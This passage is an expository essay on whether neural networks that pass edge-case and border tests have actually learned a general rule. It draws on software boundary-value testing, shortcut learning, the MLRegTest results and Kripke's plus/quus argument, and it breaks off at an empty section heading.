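# Whether passing edge-case tests shows that a learned system has the general rule

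## What a rule is, what an edge case is, and what a test can show

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, whereas a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting method, so developers have to test the system to find out what it has learned. They pay particular attention to edge cases, which are inputs at the end of a range or near the point where the right answer changes, because programs of every kind tend to go wrong there. A system that gets the edge cases right appears to have the general rule. Software testers, learning theorists, philosophers and researchers who study the insides of neural networks disagree about whether that appearance can be trusted.

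The disagreement is easiest to follow in tasks where everyone agrees on the right answers, such as arithmetic or bracket matching. One simple rule is enough for most of the argument: accept a whole number from 0 to 100 if it is at least 50, and reject it otherwise.

### Rules, functions and algorithms

A *rule* specifies the right answer for every input in some domain, including inputs that nobody has tried. The domain here has 101 numbers, and the rule "at least 50" gives the answer for each. A *function* is just the pairing of inputs with outputs, which could be written as a list of the 101 numbers, each marked "accept" or "reject". An *algorithm* is the series of steps that turns an input into an output.

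Many algorithms can compute the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives a simple example: "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" yield the same value for every number, by different steps. (The encyclopedia uses "rule" for the steps, a common usage that can be confused with the specification.) Three programs could handle the threshold task in different ways. One compares the input with 50. Another looks it up in a stored table of 101 answers. A third stores only the answers for 49 (reject) and 50 (accept), and gives the answer for whichever is closer to the input. All three give the same answer for every number in the range, so no test within it can tell them apart by their answers. They differ outside the range, where the table has no entry for an input such as 150.

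Trained networks vary in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Their clock had 59 hours. The networks typically placed each number at a point on a circle. Some then added the two angles to get the answer, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. For inputs *a* and *b*, a Clock network scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is a fixed multiple of 2π/59. A Pizza network multiplies that score by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Both scores peak at the correct sum, but the extra factor shrinks towards zero when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. Pizza networks combine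 several circles, which compensates for this. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between *a* and *b*. A Clock network reduced in the same way showed no such dependence on the difference.

Researchers dispute whether these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a family of similar candidates and the sum is the candidate those families share. They compare the two versions to programs that explore a maze in the same order but store the list of places to visit in different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology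 of Representations*, go further and report that the two kinds of network represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways. The number of algorithms therefore depends on how finely one describes the steps, but the function does not, which is one reason to distinguish "algorithm" from "function".

### Border inputs, extreme inputs and inputs outside the training range

People use "edge case" for several kinds of input, including border inputs and extreme inputs. A *border input* lies next to the point where the right answer changes. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) describes a border as a pair of inputs that are close together but belong to neighbouring regions with different correct behaviour. In the threshold task, the border pair is 49 and 50. An *extreme input*, such as 0 or 100 in that task, lies at the end of a range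 and may be far from any border.

*Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search* (2019) describes a measure that divides the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs. A high value marks a border. If "accept" counts as 1 and "reject" as 0, the pair 49 and 50 scores 1, the pair 48 and 49 scores 0, and the pair 0 and 100 scores 0.01.

Extremes and borders sometimes coincide, since a program that accepts values up to a limit should reject the next one. But a program's behaviour does not always change at its stated limit. Dobslaw and colleagues tested the date library of the programming language Julia, which has a stated maximum of 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149. The library accepted the following day, which should have been invalid. When they entered the same month and day in a year past the maximum, the library raised no error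 and gave the day as 28.

Language has no number line to show where a rule's border lies, so experts have to write pairs of examples on either side of it by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took test questions from ten datasets and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. For example, changing "dogs" to "cats" makes a true caption about a picture of two dogs false. Models scored lower on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets.

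The third kind of edge case, an input outside the training range, depends on the examples the learner saw, so it can change even when the rule doesn't. If the training numbers ran from 20 to 80, then 0 and 100 fall outside the range and the border pair falls inside it. If they ran from 60 to 100, the border pair is unfamiliar and 100 is not. A claim that a system passes the edge cases is therefore not very informative unless we know which kind were tested.

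Suppose a system must be using some threshold, and it correctly rejects 0 and accepts 100. Those two answers rule out almost nothing, because any of the 100 thresholds from 1 to 100 would produce them. If the system is instead tested at the border, and it rejects 49 and accepts 50, then its threshold must be 50, which settles all 101 answers.

If we drop the assumption that the system uses a threshold, it could assign "accept" and "reject" to the 101 numbers in any way. Either pair of tests fixes two answers and leaves 99 free, so 2 to the power 99 functions remain, roughly a 6 followed by 29 zeros. The border pair no longer has an advantage, because that advantage depended on limiting the *hypothesis class*, the set of functions the learner could have ended up with, and that limit did not come from the tests. Exactly half of the remaining functions accept 75, so a perfect score on the tests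 gives no information about the answer at 75. This situation, in which several different rules fit all the evidence so far, is called *underdetermination*.

### Training, held-out tests and distribution shift

Developers usually split their examples at random, train the system on one part, and keep the other as a *held-out test*. Success on held-out examples shows that the system has done more than memorise its training set. But both parts come from the same source and share its peculiarities. Inputs from that source are *in distribution*, inputs from a source that differs in some stated way are *out of distribution*, and the change from one source to the other is a *distribution shift*.

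*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between object and location, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. This is a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives right answers on the training data without being the intended rule. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. No test using pictures from the original source could have distinguished either shortcut from judging by shape.

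The threshold task also has shortcuts. Suppose that, by accident, every training number below 50 is odd and every one from 50 upwards is even. The function "accept even numbers" then fits all the training data and passes any held-out test from the same source. It also gets the border pair right, since 49 is odd and 50 is even. Over the full range, it is correct on 51 of 101 numbers, about the same as chance. Testing the extreme input 0 would reveal the shortcut, but so would testing an ordinary input such as 20.

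Such an outcome is possible far more often than anyone expects it to happen. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all have a red pixel in the top left corner. The data fit "say what the animal is" and "say what the animal is, but swap the answers if that pixel is not red" equally well. No one seriously expects a practical system to swap the answers. Something about the learner must rule out the second rule, because the examples do not.

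Real learners do sometimes diverge after near-identical results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same architecture and training data, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. The researchers then tried questions that swapped subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these questions, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Copies with equal averages can still make different individual mistakes, so the study does not quite show that systems with identical test answers can have learned different functions. Still, nobody could have used the ordinary scores to predict which copies would score zero. *Underspecification Presents Challenges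 for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same kind of spread in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

Researchers can also choose a shift under which two particular rules give different answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) scores models on bracket strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly. A model that only counts brackets will get every one of these strings wrong.

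### Why an error weighs more than a pass

One clear error refutes the claim that a system agrees perfectly with a rule, but even a long run of passes doesn't prove it. Philosophers of science make the same point about universal statements such as "all swans are white", which no one can conclusively verify (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Dijkstra gave the best-known version in computing in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), where he wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...".

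Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. He concluded that no one could establish the circuit's correctness without looking at how it was built.

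The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for domains small enough that one can test every input. For the threshold rule, proving agreement across the range takes all 101 tests, because two functions still fit the results after 100.

Random sampling needs many tests to catch a single error reliably. If a system is wrong only on 50, then 20 numbers drawn evenly from the range, with repeats allowed, have about an 82% chance of missing the error. A tester who goes straight to the border finds it by the second test, which is the practical reason to use border tests. Gardner and colleagues say, however, that their own border pairs have only "negative predictive power". Failing them shows that a model departs from the correct border at that spot, but a model that passes may still be wrong on an untested neighbouring input.

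An error is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the system does not match the rule perfectly. A system with one wrong answer in 101 may still be very close to the rule. The error must also be clearly more than a slip, since a system may have the rule and still misapply it. Linguists discuss this possibility as the difference between competence and performance.

### Three patterns of success

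A system may be right on every input, or it may be right on ordinary inputs and wrong at the edges. For example, a program whose threshold has drifted to 48 mishandles 48 and 49 but gets the other 99 numbers right. Engineers often see this pattern, which is why they test borders.

The remaining pattern, in which a system is right at the edges and wrong in the middle, is the puzzling one. Software testers commonly divide inputs into groups and assume, as Dobslaw and colleagues explain, that a program treats the members of a group alike, so that one member can stand for the rest. On that assumption, a program that handles 50 and 100 correctly should also handle 75. A system that uses a threshold cannot show this pattern, because correct answers on both sides of the border determine every other answer. A system that accepts 50 but rejects 49 and 75 is therefore not using a threshold at all.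 It might, for instance, hold a list of two accepted numbers, 50 and 100, which passes all four edge tests and fails on every number from 51 to 99.

A learner could arrive at something like this if famous edge cases were plentiful in its training data and it stored them one by one. Storage alone would not be enough, though. The program that remembered only 49 and 50 answered everything correctly, because it copied the nearer example and nearness happened to track the rule. Similarity is a less reliable guide when there is more than one feature. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) describes a learner that has seen a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled "fep". The learner must then label a green circle. Colour alone explains the labels, so a learner that looks for the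 smallest sufficient rule says "dax". A learner that goes by overall resemblance has no clear answer, since the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. When Dasgupta and colleagues tested standard neural networks on versions of this problem, the networks tended to go by resemblance. In a simple two-dimensional version, their behaviour fell between that of a model that could use only a straight-line rule and that of a model that used only similarity.

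### Five views of what a pass shows

Five views offer different accounts of what success on edge cases is worth.

- Severe enough tests suffice: if a system without the rule would very probably have failed, a pass is good evidence that this system has it.
- No finite record of answers fixes a rule, since some rival always fits the same record, as Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus" fits every sum that a person has so far worked out.
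- Tests certify a rule only under assumptions about the learner, and the drop from 2 to the power 99 candidates to a single one came entirely from such an assumption.
- The rule must be found inside the system, because answers alone cannot separate a general procedure from a stored list that happens to cover the questions.
- Having a rule comes in degrees, so the useful thing to ask is how far, and over which inputs, a system's behaviour keeps to it.

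## The view that severe enough tests suffice

People who judge a system by its behaviour alone usually treat a capacity as a *disposition*, a fact about what something would do in circumstances that may never arise. Sugar is soluble if it would dissolve when put in water, and a cook can establish that without a theory of crystals. In the same way, a system has the rule for addition if it would give the right sum for any pair of numbers it might receive, whatever steps it uses. On this view, all three threshold programs in the previous section have the rule "at least 50" for the numbers 0 to 100, including the one that looks up its answers in a table. It also does not matter whether the Clock and Pizza networks run two algorithms or one.

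Nobody can observe how a system would answer every question in a large domain, so a tester has to sample. The sample's value as evidence depends on what else could have produced the same answers. Suppose a system with the rule would pass a test with probability *p*, and a particular imitation would pass with probability *q*. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the rule, rather than being that imitation, by *p*/*q*. A test is *severe* when *q* is small. If the imitation can only guess between "accept" and "reject", *q* is one half for each question. Twenty correct answers in a row then multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, provided that a system with the rule never makes a mistake.

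The same number of correct answers may provide no evidence against a different shortcut. The shortcut "accept even numbers" gets 49 and 50 right every time, so its *q* is 1, and repeating that pair doesn't change the odds. The multiplication also works only if the questions are independent. A shortcut that handles one question of a certain type will probably handle the next thousand too, so those thousand questions provide about as much evidence as one.

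The case for judging by behaviour is most convincing where the system could not have memorised the answers. An alphabet of four symbols gives about 1.1 trillion strings of length 20. A network with 13,000 adjustable numbers that saw 100,000 strings in training can't be storing the answers to the rest, so if it classifies fresh strings correctly, it must be using some general pattern. That pattern may still be the wrong one, so a tester needs inputs that a wrong pattern is unlikely to get right. Software engineers have long had a method for choosing such inputs.

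### Why border tests work for written programs

*Boundary-value analysis* means testing a program on both sides of every point where its behaviour should change. It works because people write programs that decide what to do by comparing values, and a small mistake in a comparison, such as "greater than" instead of "at least", changes the result only at the boundary. *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a tool that generates tests from a program's formal specification and has an option aimed at these off-by-one errors. If a variable marks a position in a list, the tool adds one test for the first position and another for the last. It fixes the value of only one variable at a time so that the constraints do not conflict.

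Each run of a written program follows a *path*, the series of branches it takes, and the inputs that follow the same path form a region. Inputs within a region all go through the same instructions, so a correct answer for one of them is good evidence about its neighbours. Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil worked out the details in a 1981 paper, which Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983) include in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*. One of their examples reads two numbers, A and B, and sets C to B + 1 if A is greater than 5 and to B − 1 otherwise. It later checks whether C is at most 0, which in terms of the input means B ≤ −1 on the first path and B ≤ 1 on the second.

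To check a straight border in two dimensions, the tester puts two test points on the border and a third between them, a small distance ε to one side. If the program handles all three correctly, the correct border must pass between the third point and the other two, so the program's border is off by less than ε along that stretch. The tester can make ε very small, and the number of tests stays manageable because it grows only in proportion to the number of input variables and the number of comparisons on the path.

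White, Cohen and Zeil attach conditions to this guarantee. The program must not reach a right output by a wrong path, neighbouring regions must compute different functions, and both the program's border and the correct one must be straight. They also assume simple comparisons, a continuous range of inputs, and that no comparison is missing from the program. If the specification makes an exception for the input 73 and the programmer forgot it, the code has no border at 73 to test.

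Engineers have disagreed about whether the method beats random testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared tests chosen from each group of similar inputs with tests chosen at random from the whole domain, and found that the grouping added little. But they studied sampling within groups, and Dobslaw and colleagues cite later results in which border tests could find more faults than either approach.

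### What changes with a trained network

A trained network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, layer after layer, so a tester has no comparison statements to read. In one common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, so each input switches some units on and leaves others off. The pattern of on and off units is the closest thing the network has to a path through a program. But nobody chose these patterns to match the cases in a specification, and two inputs that a tester would group together can produce different patterns.

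The 1981 method takes the border from the program and checks whether it is in the right place, but someone who tests a network usually knows only where the rule's border is. Tests there can reveal whether the network changes its answer where it should, but not whether it also changes its answer somewhere else. Such an extra border is the reverse of the forgotten exception at 73, and is just as hard to find.

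Testers can look for a network's own borders. Dobslaw and colleagues mention a method that compares the activity an input produces inside a network with the activity that other inputs produce, and uses the distance to pick out images near a border. This method uses more than the network's answers. The argument shows only that a network isn't guaranteed to have large uniform regions, and it could still have them. Experiments are needed to find out how well networks do at the border.

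### MLRegTest: border pairs for 1,800 rules

*MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on strings at the borders of 1,800 rules. Each rule defines a *regular language*, a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string symbol by symbol and then accepts or rejects it. One rule accepts any string that contains "aa", and another accepts any string with an even number of a's. The languages come from 16 mathematically defined classes and use alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 symbols. The smallest automata that recognise them have between 2 and 613 states.

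For every language, the researchers trained four kinds of network on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, producing 21,600 trained networks. Half the strings in each set were in the language, and all were 20 to 29 symbols long. The simple recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks with extra machinery to control what stays in memory. The fourth kind, the transformer, is the design behind most current language models.

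Each network then took four tests, for a total of 86,400 accuracy scores. The short test strings had the same lengths as the training strings, and the long ones had 31 to 50 symbols. At each length, the researchers either drew strings at random, half from inside the language and half from outside, or drew border pairs, which they call "adversarial". A border pair consists of one string inside the language and one outside it that differ by a single edit. The researchers generated the pairs mechanically from the automaton, and they kept every training string out of the tests. Guessing would score 50% on any of the four. The mean accuracies were:

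| Test strings | Random | Border pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short (20–29 symbols) | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| Long (31–50 symbols) | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Moving from random strings to border pairs lowered accuracy by 15 or 16 percentage points, while moving to longer strings lowered it by about 5. On short strings, the error rate almost quadrupled, from 5.6% on random strings to 21.9% on border pairs.

The rule "contains aa", with an alphabet of 64 symbols, shows how a network could do so well on one test and so badly on the other. A network might accept any string with at least two a's, whether or not they are adjacent. It would then correctly accept every string in the language. A random string of 25 symbols from outside the language has two or more a's only about 5% of the time, so the network would score about 97% on random strings. A tester could easily mistake it for a system that has the rule and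 occasionally makes mistakes. But when a border pair is made by inserting a letter between the two a's of "aa", the network accepts both strings, so it scores 50% on such pairs.

In two of the 16 classes, extra length lowered accuracy more than the border did, so border pairs are not always the harder test. One of these classes contains rules that count in cycles, such as "an even number of a's". Under that rule, adding one a to any string changes the right answer, so every string is at a border, and random strings test the rule about as severely as chosen pairs do. This probably explains the exception for that class, but it doesn't explain the other.

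Jeffrey Heinz, who led the project, concludes in Stony Brook University's *How Much Does AI Really Understand* (2026) that the networks "weren't learning the same thing as the underlying pattern". This fairly describes the average network, but some did much better. GRUs averaged 90.6% over the four tests, compared with 82.6% for transformers, 82.5% for LSTMs and 79.0% for simple recurrent networks. They were the smallest networks in the study, with roughly one seventy-fifth as many adjustable numbers as the transformers. On the even-number rule with 16 symbols, a GRU that had seen only 1,000 training strings scored 99.96% on long border pairs. The transformer scored 80.92%, and the LSTM and simple recurrent network did no better than chance. Someone who thinks severe tests suffice should conclude that this GRU has the rule, at least for strings of up to 50 symbols, and that the other three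 networks do not.

The averages also depend on the training data. Mean accuracy over all four tests rose from 76.9% with 1,000 training strings to 88.7% with 100,000. The training sets contained no strings shorter than 20 symbols. Van der Poel and colleagues point out that earlier experimenters, who included short strings, found that recurrent networks could learn to count in cycles. Some of the failures may therefore come from the training data rather than from how the networks work.

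All of these networks predate 2025 and are tiny by today's standards, with between 13,000 and 1.1 million parameters, so their scores are not a measure of current large language models. Research on newer designs has used other tasks. For instance, *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) compares eleven designs on 21 regular-language tasks. In its in-distribution results for odd-or-even counting, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs score 100.0%, while one type of transformer averages 51.9%. The design therefore still matters a great deal for such rules, but these results don't measure how the newer networks would do on MLRegTest's border pairs.

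### Unfamiliar questions that do not discriminate

Van der Poel and colleagues could generate border pairs because they had an automaton for each rule, but nobody has one for reading comprehension. In areas like this, researchers usually test the system on a dataset from a different source and treat a good score as evidence of general skill. The main objection to judging by behaviour is that these out-of-distribution tests often fail to distinguish the skill from an imitation of it.

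In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. They chose five of the most downloaded models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, and trained several more themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on five datasets from other sources, and again by how little they relied on five known shortcuts. One shortcut is to favour a phrase near words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and calculated how much lower accuracy was on the second group.

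They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary SQuAD test questions, from the same source as the training data, gave a τ of 0.70. AdversarialQA and NewsQA gave slightly higher values, and TriviaQA gave over 0.8. But SearchQA gave only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09, so a developer who used NaturalQuestions to find the model least dependent on these shortcuts would have done little better than picking at random. Even a fairly high τ did not guarantee that the top-ranked model was a good choice. The model that ranked best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could have a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts.

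One problem is that datasets from different sources share the same shortcuts. The researchers trained the same type of model separately on each dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts found in SQuAD. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about 15% and 16% of their accuracy when the shortcuts didn't help, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD itself. If a shortcut works in both the training and test data, relying on it raises the test score, and *q* is close to 1. How well a dataset exposed shortcuts also had no clear relation to how well it trained models to avoid them. TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts but one of the worst for training models to avoid them.

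The study covers one task and five shortcuts, so it can't show how these datasets rank as tests of anything else. It does show that "out of distribution" describes where the questions come from, and that researchers still need to check whether a system that only imitates the rule would fail them.

In an older experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT that scored similarly on ordinary questions but differently on a targeted test that swapped subject and object. They suggest that a learner with few built-in biases can fit the training data equally well with many solutions, so each copy may learn a different one. They think stronger built-in biases may be necessary to reduce the variation.

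Later work found that the copies that answered differently also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some copies as using sentence structure and others as treating a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The two groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible networks, so sorting the copies by their scores on this kind of question gave almost the same groups as sorting them by where training had ended up. This gives some support to judging systems by their behaviour, since a well-chosen set of questions was enough to detect the difference. But even the best copy got about a third of the subject–object swaps wrong, so the copies that used sentence structure still did not have the general rule.

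### Questions the system may have seen before

A test can also become less severe over time. A model trained on internet text may have memorized questions and answers that were posted online, and well-known edge cases are especially likely to be among them. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) proves that when test questions may have been in a model's training data, the model's answers allow an accurate estimate of its performance only if a small set of inputs accounts for nearly everything it will face in use.

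For some tasks, such as pronouncing English words, a test could cover most of what users will need. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 1,000 different words make up nearly three quarters of the total, and 10,000 make up nearly 93%. It would hardly matter to users whether the system had memorised the pronunciations. But a good score would be evidence that the system is useful, not that it has a rule that extends to the remaining words.

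For a task such as arithmetic, where the possible inputs are too many and too evenly spread, the evaluator has to try the model on new inputs. Talwar shows that a small number of extra queries can help, using a program-testing technique called *self-correction*, which checks one answer against others using a known property of the rule. For example, if a program should multiply numbers by 7, its answer for 12 should equal its answer for 12 + *r* minus its answer for *r*, for any number *r*. The evaluator can choose a new *r* each time. A program that has only stored the right answer for 12 will usually fail the comparison.

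### Tests built around named rivals

Someone who defends judging by behaviour can accept all of this and reply that the tests were badly designed. To design a good test, the tester writes down the intended rule, lists other rules that would fit the training data, and looks for inputs on which they give different answers. The inputs 20 and 75, for example, distinguish the threshold rule from the shortcut "accept even numbers". In the bracket-matching study, the incorrectly nested strings distinguish a network that matches brackets correctly from one that only counts them.

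It helps to work out in advance each rival's answers as well as its score. On the pairs made by inserting a letter between the two a's of "aa", a network that looks for two a's anywhere scores 50%, as does one that guesses. A tester can distinguish them only by looking beyond the total, because the first accepts every string while the second accepts about half.

When nobody can state the rule formally, testers can follow Štefánik and colleagues and divide existing questions by whether a known shortcut solves them. This method requires no new data and does not assume that questions from a new source are free of old shortcuts.

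Border pairs can rule out even some rivals that nobody has listed. Van der Poel and colleagues generated theirs from the automaton alone, and such pairs can rule out any rival whose border is in the wrong place, if the sample includes strings from the stretch where the two borders differ. A rival that has the right border plus an extra one elsewhere would pass every pair. Random strings would probably expose it if it were wrong over a large part of the domain, so it makes sense to use both. Learning theorists have worked out in detail how the number of tests needed depends on assumptions about the learner.

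This still leaves rivals that nobody has thought of and no test happens to catch. The ratio *p*/*q* can't be calculated for them, because *q* has a value only when the imitation is specified. One can reply that a rival nobody can describe is no reason for doubt, and scientists do treat their own theories this way. The reply is more persuasive for written programs, because engineers have decades of experience with programmers' mistakes. For trained networks, the lists of known shortcuts are short. Štefánik and colleagues chose their type of question answering because it had the most extensive record of shortcuts, and they found seven, compared with three for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

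## The view that no finite record of answers fixes a rule

However many rival rules a tester rules out, someone can always describe another that passes every test so far. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known method for constructing such rivals in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Kripke was writing about people, and the argument concludes that nothing about a person makes it true that they are following one rule rather than another. This is a much stronger claim than any tester needs. Kripke did not endorse it himself and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, set out Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

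### Plus and quus

Everyone has added only finitely many numbers. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. He now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have said 5, because he has always used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*. The result of *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Every answer Jones gave before this one fits quus as well as plus.

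The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He also grants that Jones remembers his past perfectly and calculates without mistakes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. He asks what makes it true that Jones meant plus. Kripke calls the suggestion that Jones meant quus "absolutely wild", but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false.

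Jones's past answers can't establish that he meant plus. He might reply that he was following instructions for adding *x* and *y*: count out *x* marbles and *y* marbles, push the two heaps together and count the result. But Jones has counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" he meant "quount", which gives the usual number unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of them with 57 or more marbles, when it gives 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction in the same way. Kripke goes through about ten candidates for the missing fact, including mental images, feelings and the simplicity of plus, and has the sceptic reject them all. If nothing made it true that Jones meant plus in the past, nothing makes it true now, and the same goes for every other word he uses.

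### Grue, and two claims that are easy to confuse

Nelson Goodman had already found a similar puzzle about evidence. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he introduced the word "grue". In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a thing is grue if it is green before some chosen date and blue from then on. Until that date, every observation of a green emerald fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two statements make different predictions about how emeralds will look afterwards.

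"Grue" can seem artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. He added "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen from then on".

In Goodman's puzzle, there is a fact about which colour emeralds will turn out to be, but it is hard to say why past observations support one prediction over its rival. This gives the first claim, that a finite record of answers does not tell us which rule someone is following. Kripke's sceptic makes a second claim, that there is no fact about which rule they are following.

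The first claim can be true when the second is false. In the threshold task, right answers for 49 and 50 did not show what an unknown program would do with 75. But there is a fact about what it will do, and a tester can discover it by entering 75 or reading the program's code.

### What edge cases add to the record

If the tester asks for 68 + 57 and the system answers 125, it is not computing quus. But the cutoff of 57 in the definition of quus is arbitrary. Replacing it with any number larger than those in the test gives a new function that fits the whole record, including the answer that ruled out quus. Testing numbers with 20 digits, or 200, only raises the point where the next such function departs from addition.

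Rival functions can also differ from addition inside the tested range, just as two right answers in the threshold task left the other 99 answers undetermined. A test of 10,000 of the million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 might include the smallest and largest sums and many with difficult carries. But for each of the 990,000 untested sums, some function gives a wrong answer there and agrees with addition everywhere else.

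Edge cases are still worth testing because they can rule out realistic alternatives to the general rule, such as addition without carrying. But they only add answers to a finite record, and unless the tester can try every input, more than one function will always fit that record.

### What the system would answer

Someone who treats a capacity as a disposition can reply to the sceptic that the relevant facts include what Jones would answer as well as what he has answered. On this view, Jones means plus because he would answer any sum correctly.

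Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to add them. A function that matches addition for every number he could handle, and gives 5 for the rest, fits all his dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there before it decayed. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Jones could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but nobody would conclude that he has the potential to become world champion.

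Boghossian seems right about this, and his point also applies to a network with a fixed maximum input length. Such a network has no disposition to answer sums longer than that, and an enlarged version would be a different network. But the objection does not apply to sums that fit within the limit.

The second objection concerns errors. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and gets the answer wrong, but if his dispositions settle what he means, then he means "addition without carrying" and his answer is right. Jared Warren (2020) tries to repair the view by counting only the answers a person gives stably in normal conditions, when nothing interferes with their thinking. *Rule‐Following II* (Reiland 2024) describes two difficulties with this. Miller and Sultanescu doubt that anyone can specify the normal conditions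 in a way that excludes quus-like meanings without mentioning meaning. Guardo asks why the dispositions that leave out the mistakes should settle the meaning, when the full set is just as real.

Both objections rest on Kripke's complaint that a disposition concerns what Jones will say, while meaning addition by "plus" concerns what he ought to say. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but much less of one for a tester. If a system always drops the carry, "addition without carrying" accurately describes what it does, and its answers are wrong according to the specification.

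### Whether some rules are more natural than others

David Lewis accepted the naive answer to the sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he defended it by arguing that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they correspond more closely to the objective structure of the world. Green is more natural than grue, and adding is more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers. Lewis held that when several interpretations fit everything a person has said and would say, the correct one assigns the most natural meanings. This would also break the tie between "green" and "grue", since naturalness does not depend on which words one starts with.

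Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Merino-Rajme objects that facts about naturalness can't guide speakers, who have no access to them. Reiland accepts this objection to Lewis's idea as an account of what words mean, but not as an account of what thoughts are about, because a mind can think about tables without consulting anything. Chalmers finds the general idea interesting but sees little reason to believe its most radical versions, in which the world fixes what we refer to largely independently of how our minds work.

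Even if Lewis is right about meaning, a tester would still need a reason to think that the learner itself favours simple functions. His principle is a way to interpret a speaker whose behaviour fits both plus and quus. It does not make a training procedure produce the more natural of the two functions, and a network that has learned quus will answer 5 to 68 + 57 however unnatural that function is.

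### Correction by a community

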